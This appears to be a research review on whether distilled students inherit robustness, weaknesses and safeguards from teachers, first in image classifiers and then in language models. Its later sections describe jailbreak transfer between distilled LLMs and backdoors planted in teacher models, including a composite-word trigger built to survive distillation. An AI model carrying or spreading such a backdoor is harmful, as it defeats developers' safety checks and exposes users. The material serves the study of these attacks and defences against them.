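Matching features was enough to pass on most of the robustness, whereas soft labels passed on almost none. The depth of the features also mattered. With the rest of the method unchanged, matching only the first layer gave 0.31%, matching only the middle block gave 39.37%, and matching only the last block gave 33.13%.

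MixACM also did much better than KDIGA on ImageNet. Its ResNet50 student, taught by a robust ResNet50, reached 48.4% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 33.6% at 4/255. KDIGA's ResNet50 student reached 31.9% at a smaller radius of about 1.3/255. The teachers came from different groups and the MixACM student trained for more than twice as long, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

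Matching features probably transfers more robustness than matching outputs, because features contain more information that the true labels lack. Vaishnavi and colleagues point out that an accurate teacher's outputs closely resemble the labels, so matching them may teach the student little beyond what the labels would. A penultimate layer with 512 values also contains information about how the teacher reached its answer. Once a student has robust features, its last layer can learn from the true labels without necessarily reintroducing fragile features.

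But the student must be able to compute those features. When Vaishnavi and colleagues used a robust ResNet50 as the teacher, another ResNet50 reached 47.54% robust accuracy, a ResNet18 reached 40.56%, and a VGG11 reached only 23.74%, although the VGG11 had been a good teacher for a ResNet50. With MixACM, a very small WideResNet student scored only 1.15%, while the same design scored 38.85% with adversarial training. These methods are therefore better suited to training a large robust network from a smaller one than to compression, the usual purpose of distillation.

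Feature matching counts as inheritance only if the teacher has to be robust, and neither paper's main experiments include a non-robust teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) provides some evidence from a related problem, training networks whose robustness can be proved. Its student matches a teacher's features on clean images, and the paper reports that the benefit depends on a robust teacher. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 2/255, teacher features from clean images even worked better than those from attacked images. This supports inheritance through features, but it doesn't directly test the clean-input methods, because the student's own training was not limited to clean inputs.

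No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to have improved on these while training the student only on clean images. Research has largely shifted to training students on attacked images as well. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) added gradient matching to this kind of training, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines why such training sometimes fails even with a robust teacher.

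## What does training on attacked inputs add, and why do some robust teachers fail?

Training on attacked inputs makes a distilled student much more robust than distilling on clean inputs does, and often more robust than adversarial training without a teacher. Most of that robustness comes from the attacked inputs rather than the teacher. In the first experiments with adversarially robust distillation (ARD), a robust teacher accounted for roughly 4 to 8 percentage points of a student's 50% robust accuracy. In later experiments, some of the most robust publicly available teachers added no robustness, apparently because they were too confident about training images that are hard for the student.

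### How ARD works

Goldblum and colleagues changed one thing in the distillation loss. The teacher still answers for the clean image x, but the student has to give that answer for an attacked version, x + δ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q^{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,q^{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_s(x)$$

The second term is the student's ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and it disappears at their usual setting of α = 1. Each training step works as follows:

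1. Take a batch of clean images and the teacher's soft labels for them.
2. Attack the current student with ten steps of PGD, looking for the change within 8/255 that most raises its loss on the true label.
3. Update the student so that its output on each attacked image moves towards the teacher's output on the clean one.
4. Repeat with the next batch and new attacks.

Adversarial training follows the same steps but uses the true label instead of the teacher's output. Even at α = 1, ARD uses true labels to create the attacks. The teacher never processes an attacked image, so the trainer can compute the teacher's outputs once and store them.

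The table shows MobileNetV2 students on two datasets. The teacher was the TRADES-trained WideResNet for CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained WideResNet for CIFAR-100:

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-input distillation | 85.6% | 21.69% | 25.54% | 1.30% |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% | 55.62% | 22.80% |
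| ARD | 82.63% | 50.42% | 55.47% | 27.64% |
| The teacher itself | 84.92% | 56.61% | 59.90% | 28.36% |

ARD worked with both of these teachers, although distillation on clean images had transferred little of their robustness. On CIFAR-100, the student scored within a point of its teacher.

ARD also tolerates true labels better than distillation on clean inputs does. The CIFAR-100 ARD student was trained with a 7% weight on true labels, a setting that left a clean-input student with 0.00% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 5% weight lowered the ARD student's robust accuracy from 50.42% to 46.28% and raised its clean accuracy to 84.70%. The labels do less damage in ARD probably because they apply only to the clean image, while the teacher's output still determines what the student learns about the attacked one.

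These results held up under stronger attacks. After 1,000 steps of PGD, the CIFAR-10 student kept 49.98% accuracy, against 46.51% for the adversarially trained network. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) later reported AutoAttack results for the same kind of student, apparently trained by the same teacher. ARD scored 48.34% and adversarial training 46.32%, so the robustness is real, but the advantage over adversarial training shrank to 2 points.

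ARD is as slow as adversarial training, which takes about eight times as long as clean-input distillation. Goldblum and colleagues therefore designed a faster version that trains on each batch several times in a row and uses a single gradient computation to update both the attack and the weights. It took about as long as clean-input distillation and gave a MobileNetV2 student 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 21.69% for the clean-input student of the same teacher. The clean-input student of the ResNet18 teacher was slightly more robust, at 38.21%, although its clean accuracy was almost 7 points lower. This contradicts the paper's claim that the faster version's student was more robust than any of the clean-input students.

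### How much of the robustness comes from the teacher?

In clean-input distillation, students of an ordinary teacher had no robust accuracy at all. In ARD, the same control gives a very different result:

| Teacher's design | Ordinary teacher | Robust teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 44.61% | 50.22% | 5.6 points |
| WideResNet | 42.51% | 50.42% | 7.9 points |

All four students were MobileNetV2s trained with ARD on CIFAR-10. Those with ordinary teachers were slightly less robust than a MobileNetV2 trained adversarially without a teacher, which scored 46.90%. A robust teacher added only about 3.5 points to that score.

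The difference is therefore 3.5 to 8 points out of about 50, depending on the control. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Part of the gap may also reflect a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images, since the students of ordinary teachers were 2 to 5 points more accurate on those images.

Some students became more robust than their teachers, which is more evidence that much of their robustness comes from the training itself. An adversarially trained ResNet18 teacher had 44.46% robust accuracy, and ARD trained a student with the same architecture to 51.21%, a gain of about 7 points that the student can't have inherited. When a MobileNetV2 taught another MobileNetV2, however, the gain was only about 1 point (from 46.90% to 47.95%). The ResNet18 was an unusually weak teacher, less robust than the much smaller MobileNetV2,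 so it left more room for improvement.

Zi and colleagues point out that TRADES is itself a kind of distillation, in which the network acts as its own teacher. TRADES is therefore a strict baseline for measuring what a separate teacher adds. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 49.23% with TRADES and 49.19% with ARD, so the separate teacher brought no benefit there. With MobileNetV2, however, ARD led TRADES by 1.2 points.

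### Using the teacher's answers everywhere

Zi and colleagues suspected that the true labels in ARD's attack were holding it back. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), removes true labels from the whole procedure. The attack looks for the change that moves the student furthest from the teacher's clean-image answer, and training then pulls the student back towards that answer on both versions of the image:

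$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D(x+\delta), \qquad \mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,D(x) + \alpha\,D(x+\delta)$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's output on the image in brackets and the teacher's output on the clean image x. The temperature is fixed at 1.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, measured at each network's best point during training:

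| Student | Adversarial training | TRADES | ARD | RSLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.83% | 49.23% | 49.19% | 51.49% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 46.32% | 47.17% | 48.34% | 50.17% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 21.79% | 23.94% | 25.65% | 26.70% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 24.71% | 24.16% | 25.53% | 26.12% |

Zi and colleagues then replaced ARD's attack and training loss, separately and together, for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the same number of passes through the data as RSLAD, ARD scored 49.70%. Replacing only the attack raised this to 50.35%, replacing only the loss gave 49.94%, and replacing both gave 51.49%. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains, but all of these differences are small.

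The gain from the new attack conflicts with the earlier work of Goldblum and colleagues, who also tried attacks that maximise the difference from the teacher but found that they lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Zi and colleagues used a temperature of 1 instead of 30, which may explain why the results differ.

They also found, as *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* summarises their result, that a student's robustness rises with its teacher's strength up to a moderately larger teacher and then declines. They called this robust saturation. The usual explanation was that a small student can't keep up with a very large teacher.

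### Robust teachers that make students worse

In the December 2025 paper, two researchers at KAIST tested this explanation with much stronger teachers than earlier researchers had used. They took 15 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and distilled each into a ResNet-18 with six methods, including ARD and RSLAD. All 15 teachers scored above 55% under AutoAttack, and no student reached 54%, so none of the teachers was too weak to be useful.

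Averaged over the six methods, the students of five teachers were nevertheless less robust than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no separate teacher (46.46%). The most robust teacher was one of the five. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and its students' average robustness was about −0.3.

Teacher size does not explain the pattern either. Four of the teachers used the same WideResNet architecture with 36 million parameters, but their students averaged 41.8%, 42.1%, 48.1% and 48.5%.

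The paper follows four teachers in detail. RobustBench names networks after the first author of the paper behind each one, and the table uses those names. The students are ResNet-18s trained with RSLAD:

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's drop from its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |
| Rebuffi | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
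| Gowal | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| Chen | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |

The last column measures robust overfitting by the drop in accuracy under PGD. In robust overfitting, a common problem in adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls, even though accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Students distilled from the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers overfitted badly, while those distilled from the Rebuffi and Chen teachers hardly did.

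With some teachers, ARD is no better than adversarial training. A ResNet-18 scored 40.85% under AutoAttack with adversarial training and 40.79% with ARD from the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, ARD reached 50.82%. Depending on the teacher, ARD can therefore add anywhere from nothing to 10 points over adversarial training, though the larger gain shrinks to about 4 points if TRADES is the baseline.

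### Attacks that leave the teacher unmoved

The researchers traced the difference to the teacher's response to attacks made on the student. Write δₛ for the change that attacks the student, δₜ for the change that attacks the teacher, and f for the teacher's probabilities. They call an attacked image transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(f(x+\delta_s)\,\|\,f(x)\right) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\left(f(x+\delta_s)\,\|\,f(x+\delta_t)\right)$$

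An image counts as transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's output closer to where the teacher's own attack would put it than to where it started. For example, with two classes, a teacher might give the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under its own attack. If the student's attack lowers the probability to 0.7, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.02, so the image counts as transferable. If the student's attack lowers the probability only to 0.88, the image does not count.

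The teacher gives the right answer every time in this example. The paper's summary describes transferable examples as attacks that remain effective against the teacher, but they rarely fool it. In the researchers' tests, two teachers correctly classified about 99% of training images attacked through their students. The measure therefore reflects whether the same inputs make both networks less certain, not how often the attacks fool the teacher.

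Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable images correlates with the students' average AutoAttack accuracy at about 0.94. The share was 98% for the Chen teacher, 68% for Rebuffi, 20% for Bartoldson and 15% for Gowal.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* explains the link through confidence. The Bartoldson and Gowal teachers stay almost certain of their answers on images that attack the student, so their soft labels are nearly as hard as true labels. The student then fits details of its particular training set. To measure this, the researchers trained students on separate halves of the data and compared their answers under attack. If p is a student's set of probabilities on an attacked test image with true class y, and p̄ is the normalised geometric mean of p over the different training sets, the average loss splits into two parts:

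$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_y\right] = -\log \bar{p}_y + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\bar{p}\,\|\,p\right)\right]$$

The first part is the error of the typical student. The second, which the paper calls adversarial variance, is large when students trained on different images disagree. It was 0.006 for the Chen teacher's students and 0.306 for the Gowal teacher's.

To test the effect of confidence directly, the researchers mixed a growing share of the true label into the answers of the Rebuffi teacher, whose students had done well. Variance and overfitting both rose steadily. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different teachers, because only the confidence of the training targets changed.

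The evidence for transferability as the cause is weaker. The share of transferable images depends on the finished student as well as the teacher, so it could be a result of successful distillation. In another experiment, the researchers trained a student of the Bartoldson teacher on all 50,000 images for 90 passes through the data, and then continued with only some of them:

| Images used after pass 90 | Number | AutoAttack |
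|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 44.42% |
| Only the non-transferable ones | 45,161 | 43.05% |
| Only the transferable ones | 4,839 | 44.00% |

Training on only the transferable images, a tenth of the total, produced a slightly more robust student than training on the other nine tenths. However, that student was still less robust than the TRADES baseline.

The paper's remedy, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), keeps all the images but weights each one by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. Entropy is zero when the teacher is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, an image whose top class gets 50% from the teacher has about 23 times the weight of one whose top class gets 99%, if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes.

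SAAD builds on two newer methods that also ask the teacher about attacked images. One, AdaAD, looks for the nearby image on which student and teacher disagree most and trains the student to match the teacher there. The other is the indirect gradient matching (IGDM) of Lee and colleagues, which also compares how the two networks' outputs change around the input. Goldblum and colleagues had found that using the teacher's answer to the attacked image lowered both clean and robust accuracy. These later methods did better with a suitable teacher. With Chen, a ResNet-18 scored 50.82% under AutoAttack with ARD, 52.21% with RSLAD, 53.24% with AdaAD and 53.45% with AdaAD and IGDM combined. But AdaAD trained about 14 times more slowly than ARD, and guidance near the input didn't rescue the students of unsuitable teachers:

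| Method | Bartoldson teacher | Gowal teacher |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no separate teacher | 46.46% | 46.46% |
| ARD | 41.66% | 40.79% |
| AdaAD | 44.55% | 43.27% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 44.94% | 44.76% |
| SAAD | 50.34% | 50.35% |

These are AutoAttack scores for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs. SAAD also led AdaAD with IGDM on CIFAR-100 (27.58% vs. 24.81%) and Tiny-ImageNet (23.42% vs. 22.52%).

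The reweighting contributes less than the table suggests, because SAAD also averages the student's weights over the later part of training, a standard defence against overfitting that the other methods lacked. When the researchers added weight averaging to AdaAD with IGDM, its score with the Gowal teacher rose from 44.76% to 48.18%. About 3.4 of SAAD's 5.6 extra points may therefore come from the averaging, leaving about 2 for the rest of the method. Changing the teacher made a bigger difference than either. A student taught by the Chen network scored 53.45% without any reweighting, 3 points more than SAAD achieved with a teacher that was 17 points more robust than Chen.

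### Training images the student cannot learn

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (May 2026), by the same two researchers, treats the shortage of transferable examples as a symptom and looks for the cause in a fixed set of difficult training images.

To find them, the researchers trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, ten with each of six procedures: adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers in the table above. They took each network at its most robust point in training and attacked every training image. All 60 networks classified the same 21,899 of the 50,000 images correctly and the same 5,217 incorrectly, and the researchers call the second group robustly unlearnable. The size of that group depends on the student, with 8,979 images for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet.

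Their theory shows why a teacher's confidence on such images could do harm. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and −1, and each network has a single output f that is positive for one class and negative for the other. With σ as the logistic function, which converts an output into a probability, the gradient of the distillation loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial (y f_s)} = \sigma(y f_s) - \sigma(y f_t)$$

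where f_s is the student's output on the attacked image and f_t the teacher's on the clean one. Now take an image whose only robust feature is one that the student cannot represent. The student's output is close to zero, so its probability for the right class is 0.5. If the teacher is equally unsure, the gradient is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the student leaves the image alone. If the teacher is certain, the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and training keeps pushing the student towards the right answer. The only other thing that identifies the image is random noise, so the student memorises it. An attacker can then use that same noise pattern to fool the student on new images that it would otherwise get right.

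For a two-layer network, the researchers prove that the uncertain teacher's student reaches a robust test error near zero, at least for a long stretch of training, while the confident teacher's student has a robust test error of about 50% or more. Both students learn the useful feature first. Training on the confident teacher's labels gives almost the same gradient as training on the true labels, which fits the finding that ARD from the Gowal teacher scores about the same as plain adversarial training.

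The proof relies on strong simplifications. It assumes that the student network cannot detect the second feature, and it allows only a handful of unlearnable images, whereas a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for a ResNet-18. The experiments on real images are therefore more important than the theorem.

The most direct experiment shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and left the rest correct. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 still learned nearly all of the shuffled labels, and its accuracy on attacked test images changed over training just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously reduced that accuracy. The network evidently learns very little of general use from the unlearnable images.

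In another experiment, the researchers replaced between 0% and 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As that share rose, adversarial training and distillation from the Gowal teacher both led to more overfitting, but the student distilled from the Chen teacher remained stable.

The attack radius also changes how many images are unlearnable. Here are the robust accuracies of ResNet-18 students of two teachers, trained and tested at each radius:

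| Attack radius | Unlearnable images | Chen's student | Gowal's student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% | 0.7 points |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% | 6.6 points |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% | 11.0 points |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% | 13.6 points |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% | 12.8 points |

The choice between these teachers hardly matters when almost no images are unlearnable. This trend matches the theory's prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unlearnable images, because a larger radius makes the whole task harder.

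*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* proposes choosing a different teacher as the remedy. An engineer trains one reference network adversarially, collects the training images it gets wrong under attack at the point in training when it is most robust, and measures the average entropy of each candidate teacher's predictions on the attacked versions of those images. Across 19 public teachers, this entropy correlated with the student's robust accuracy at above 0.9, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict the student's. The test requires one run of adversarial training, which takes far less compute than distilling every candidate.

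A comparison over five distillation methods shows how much the choice matters. The uncertain teacher was a larger version of Chen, and the confident one a larger version of Gowal:

| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher, AutoAttack | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Student, AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student, PGD | 42.46% | 54.97% |
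| Student's drop from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

Overfitting late in training explains only part of this difference. If the drops refer to PGD accuracy, the students peaked at about 49.7% and 55.5%. Stopping training at those peaks would have reduced the gap from 12.5 points to about 6, with the confident teacher's students still behind.

### Do the two explanations agree?

The two explanations are mostly compatible. Both attribute the failures to overconfident teachers and the overfitting that follows, and both use entropy to detect the problem. They differ on the root cause. The 2025 paper calls the lack of transferable examples the primary cause, while the 2026 paper attributes the failures to the difference between what the teacher and the student can learn. The 2026 explanation is more convincing because shuffling the labels and changing the training set manipulate the proposed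 cause instead of only measuring it. It doesn't independently confirm the earlier work, though, because the same researchers wrote both papers and used many of the same teachers.

The 2026 account also restores part of the explanation that the earlier account had called incomplete. A small student does struggle on some images that a large teacher handles well, but the harm comes from the teacher's confidence on those images, not its size. A very large teacher that is unsure about them, such as Rebuffi, can still teach well.

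A limit in the students' architecture does not easily explain the result for one of the 15 teachers. This teacher was a ResNet-18, like its students, which averaged only 45.37% under AutoAttack, below the TRADES baseline. A student with the same architecture could represent anything the teacher does. The teacher's training data included images from generative models, so perhaps the students lacked the data, or the right training procedure, to learn the same features. If so, "unlearnable" features are ones that a student fails to learn from 50,000 images, even though its architecture could represent them.

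A teacher can also become overconfident by memorising its training images. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and used two versions as teachers, one from its most robust point and one from the end of training, after it had overfitted. The first teacher reduced overfitting in a new ResNet-18, and the second made it worse. Memorisation would also explain why one WideResNet passed on so little robustness through clean images, so it may harm distillation on both clean and attacked images.

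If this account is right, a good teacher's labels help partly by marking which images the student should ignore. This is a weaker form of inheritance than passing on robust features. A useful control would be to train a network adversarially without a teacher, labeling the unlearnable images with equal probability for every class. If that network matched the Chen teacher's students, the teacher's robustness would matter much less than its low confidence on those images. Neither paper appears to include this test.

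### Certified training and vision-language models

The teacher's robustness seems to matter more in certified training, which aims for provable robustness. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, feature matching helped only with a robust teacher, whereas ARD from an ordinary teacher still gave a MobileNetV2 over 40% robust accuracy. These findings are compatible because the first is about what the teacher adds to already robust training, and an ordinary teacher added nothing to ARD either.

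The question of ordinary teachers arises in practice with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* cites several projects, some from 2026, that train such models further on attacked images, though its own experiments cover only image classifiers. The obvious teacher for this training is the original model, which usually has had no adversarial training. MobileNetV2 students of the ordinary ResNet18 and WideResNet were about 4 points more accurate on clean images than the network that had adversarial training alone, but 2 to 4 points less robust. If vision-language models behave similarly, an ordinary teacher may be useful mainly for preserving what the original model could already do, while the attacks supply the robustness.

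## Do language models inherit their teachers' weaknesses and safeguards?

Language-model students can inherit a fault deliberately planted in their teacher if the distillation data elicit traces of it in the teacher's outputs. There is less evidence on natural weaknesses, and most of it concerns attacks that transfer from student to teacher. Students lose refusals more easily than they inherit them, since distillation on ordinary tasks can weaken the refusals they already had.

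### What changes when the data are text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer anyway.

An attacker can reword a jailbreak request completely, so jailbreaks have no equivalent of robust accuracy within a distance ε. Researchers instead measure how often prompts from a fixed collection succeed. The result depends on the collection, the number of attempts and the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded, which is usually another language model.

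Students also tend to get less information from their teachers. Image students usually learn from full class probabilities, but many text students see only the teacher's written answers. If y is the teacher's answer to a prompt x, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p^{\text{student}}\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}\right)$$

Training a student on answers sampled from the teacher's unmodified probabilities would teach it the same thing as matching those probabilities directly if the number of answers were unlimited, but a few answers teach it much less. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 0.001, a student that matches probabilities is trained on that number every time, while a student that learns from text gets the word in only about one of every thousand samples.

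In most of the image experiments, the student began with random weights, but a text student is often a finished chat model that already refuses some requests. The proper baseline for a text student is therefore the same model before distillation.

### Jailbreaks made on the student and tried on the teacher

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested whether distillation on a teacher's harmless answers makes jailbreaks transfer more often. The details below come from the June 2025 version, titled *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*.

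They began by comparing 20 openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. To measure how similar two models are, they took these steps:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests.
2. For each instruction, record the model's internal activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through its layers.
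3. Find the 100 other instructions whose activations are closest, and link the instruction to them.
4. Count how many of these links the two models have in common.

If G is a model's set of links, the similarity of models A and B is

$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

A score of 1 means that both models place exactly the same instructions close together. Choosing the links at random would give about 0.005.

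Angell and colleagues then applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model, and a judge scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). They call the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A single response would have been an unreliable measure, because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

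The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models, but no highly similar pair had weak transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are closely related versions of Llama.

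A correlation like this could arise because similar models had similar safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore used distillation to make models more similar and checked whether transfer rose:

| Teacher | Student | Increase in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |

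In the last row, the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 nearest neighbours to sharing about 59. Part of this increase may be limited to text from the training data, because the 10,000 instructions in the similarity test apparently also appeared there. When the teacher and student both came from the Llama family, distillation hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already so similar.

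Each student made one training pass over its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. The training data also included 5,120 refusals of harmful requests, which the student itself had written before distillation.

To measure transfer, the researchers selected the prompts with a strength of at least τ on the student and averaged their success on the teacher:

$$\text{transfer}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{x \in A_\tau} \text{success}_{\text{teacher}}(x), \qquad A_\tau = \{x : \text{strength}_{\text{student}}(x) \ge \tau\}$$

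They graphed the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Transfer rose during distillation in all three pairs and at every threshold, with the clearest gains for the strongest jailbreaks. It also rose when they computed new attacks on each student before and after distillation. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) described the gain with these new attacks as marginal for the smallest pair and roughly 50% or more for the larger ones. Those are relative increases, so a 50% gain could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

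### Did the students gain weaknesses or lose them?

Angell and colleagues conclude that students inherit their teachers' jailbreak vulnerabilities, but their experiment measures how many of the prompts that work on the student also work on the teacher. To test inheritance, it would need to measure how many of the prompts that work on the teacher also work on the student. Attacks on copied image classifiers raise the same problem, because they too are transferred from the copy to the original.

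Suppose that 50 prompts work on the teacher and 100 on the student, with 40 in common. Transfer from student to teacher is 40%, and transfer from teacher to student is 80%. Now suppose distillation makes the student resist 20 of the prompts that never worked on the teacher. Transfer from student to teacher rises to 40 out of 80, or 50%, even though the student has gained no weakness. Transfer from teacher to student stays at 80%.

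Something like this happened in at least one case. Before distillation, a well-known role-playing jailbreak had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B but did poorly on Llama-3.1 8B. Angell reported in the talk that Qwen became much more resistant to it after learning from Llama. That would have removed prompts of this type from the set of strong prompts and raised the set's average success on Llama. They make up only 3% of the collection but probably a larger share of the strong prompts, since most jailbreaks rarely worked.

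This problem affects the fixed collection more than the newly computed attacks. The newly computed attacks transferred better, which suggests that the two models came to share more weaknesses. A control student trained on another model's answers would show whether the gain depends on the particular teacher. The most direct test would be to compute attacks on the teacher and try them on the student before and after distillation.

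The reason similar models share jailbreaks is also somewhat uncertain. The 2026 abstract reports that jailbreaks based on personas transfer far more often than those that disguise the request in a cipher. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that a cipher attack also fails when the second model can't decode the cipher.

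*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) identifies a limit of the shared-representation account. In its experiments, attacks that altered a language model's internal activations instead of its prompt jailbroke that model but did not transfer to others. The paper also proves, in a simple setting, that two networks can produce identical outputs from different internal representations. A student could therefore match its teacher's answers and still be unaffected by attacks developed on the teacher's activations. In models that process both images and text, however, such attacks could transfer when the models' internal representations were closely enough aligned.

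### Backdoors in the teacher

A backdoor is a fault that someone deliberately trains into a model. The model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Inheritance is easier to detect with a backdoor than with a natural weakness, because a model trained independently should not react to the trigger.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six teachers with previously published backdoors into clean copies of Llama-2 Chat 7B. The students matched the teachers' full token probabilities on Alpaca. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger:

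| Backdoor | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| VPI | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| RLHF-p | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The trigger raised the harmful-response rate in only three of the students, by at most 3 points. With 300 requests, differences that small could largely be chance. Even the last teacher, which complied 93% of the time when triggered, passed on almost none of this behavior.

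De Muri and colleagues attribute this failure to the rarity of the triggers, which are words or phrases that appear in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. The teacher's outputs on clean data can pass on a behaviour only if the data constrain the student in the relevant direction, and the Alpaca data hardly did.

They then built a backdoor whose trigger combines several words that are common individually but rarely occur together. The full trigger almost never appears in the distillation data, so the teacher's answers look harmless. But each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, and a student that matches those probabilities learns to associate the words with that behaviour.

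The main teacher was a backdoored Llama-3.1 8B, and the student was Llama-3.2 3B. With this trigger, students gave harmful answers up to about 60% of the time. Students of a clean teacher did so about 10% of the time without a trigger, or about 20% if they had trained on mathematics problems. In the most successful case, the backdoor added about 40 percentage points over the higher baseline. It sometimes transferred strongly even when the distillation data differed from what the attacker had expected.

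These figures apply to distillation on full probabilities. A student trained on a modest number of written answers would be much less likely to learn such slight shifts. Written answers can still carry hidden information, though. De Muri and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which students picked up a teacher's biases, sometimes from unrelated data such as sequences of numbers.

### A spelling mistake that students copied

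Mason-Williams and colleagues planted a much more visible fault. They trained their teacher, a small model that writes one character at a time, on Shakespeare's text with "the" replaced by "tha". They report that distillation reliably passed specific errors of this kind to students.

The study has two controls, the independently trained model and the one distilled with an uninformative target. Neither can learn "tha" from a teacher, so a student that writes it more often than both probably copied it from its teacher.

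The distillation weight on the teacher, α, should have a large effect. Suppose the student's own text has the correct spelling, "the", but the teacher gives "a" a probability of 0.9 where the "e" belongs. With α = 0.9, the student's target for "a" is 0.81, so it learns to write "tha". With α = 0.1, the target is 0.09, and the student will usually spell the word correctly. This fits the study's broader finding that the bias towards copying a teacher's errors grew with α.

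"The" is one of the most common words in English, so this fault affects the teacher's probabilities in almost every passage, whereas a rare trigger hardly affects them. The experiment therefore shows that a student can copy a frequent error. It provides little evidence about vulnerability to attack, since the teacher makes the mistake on ordinary text without an attacker.

### A behaviour nobody planted

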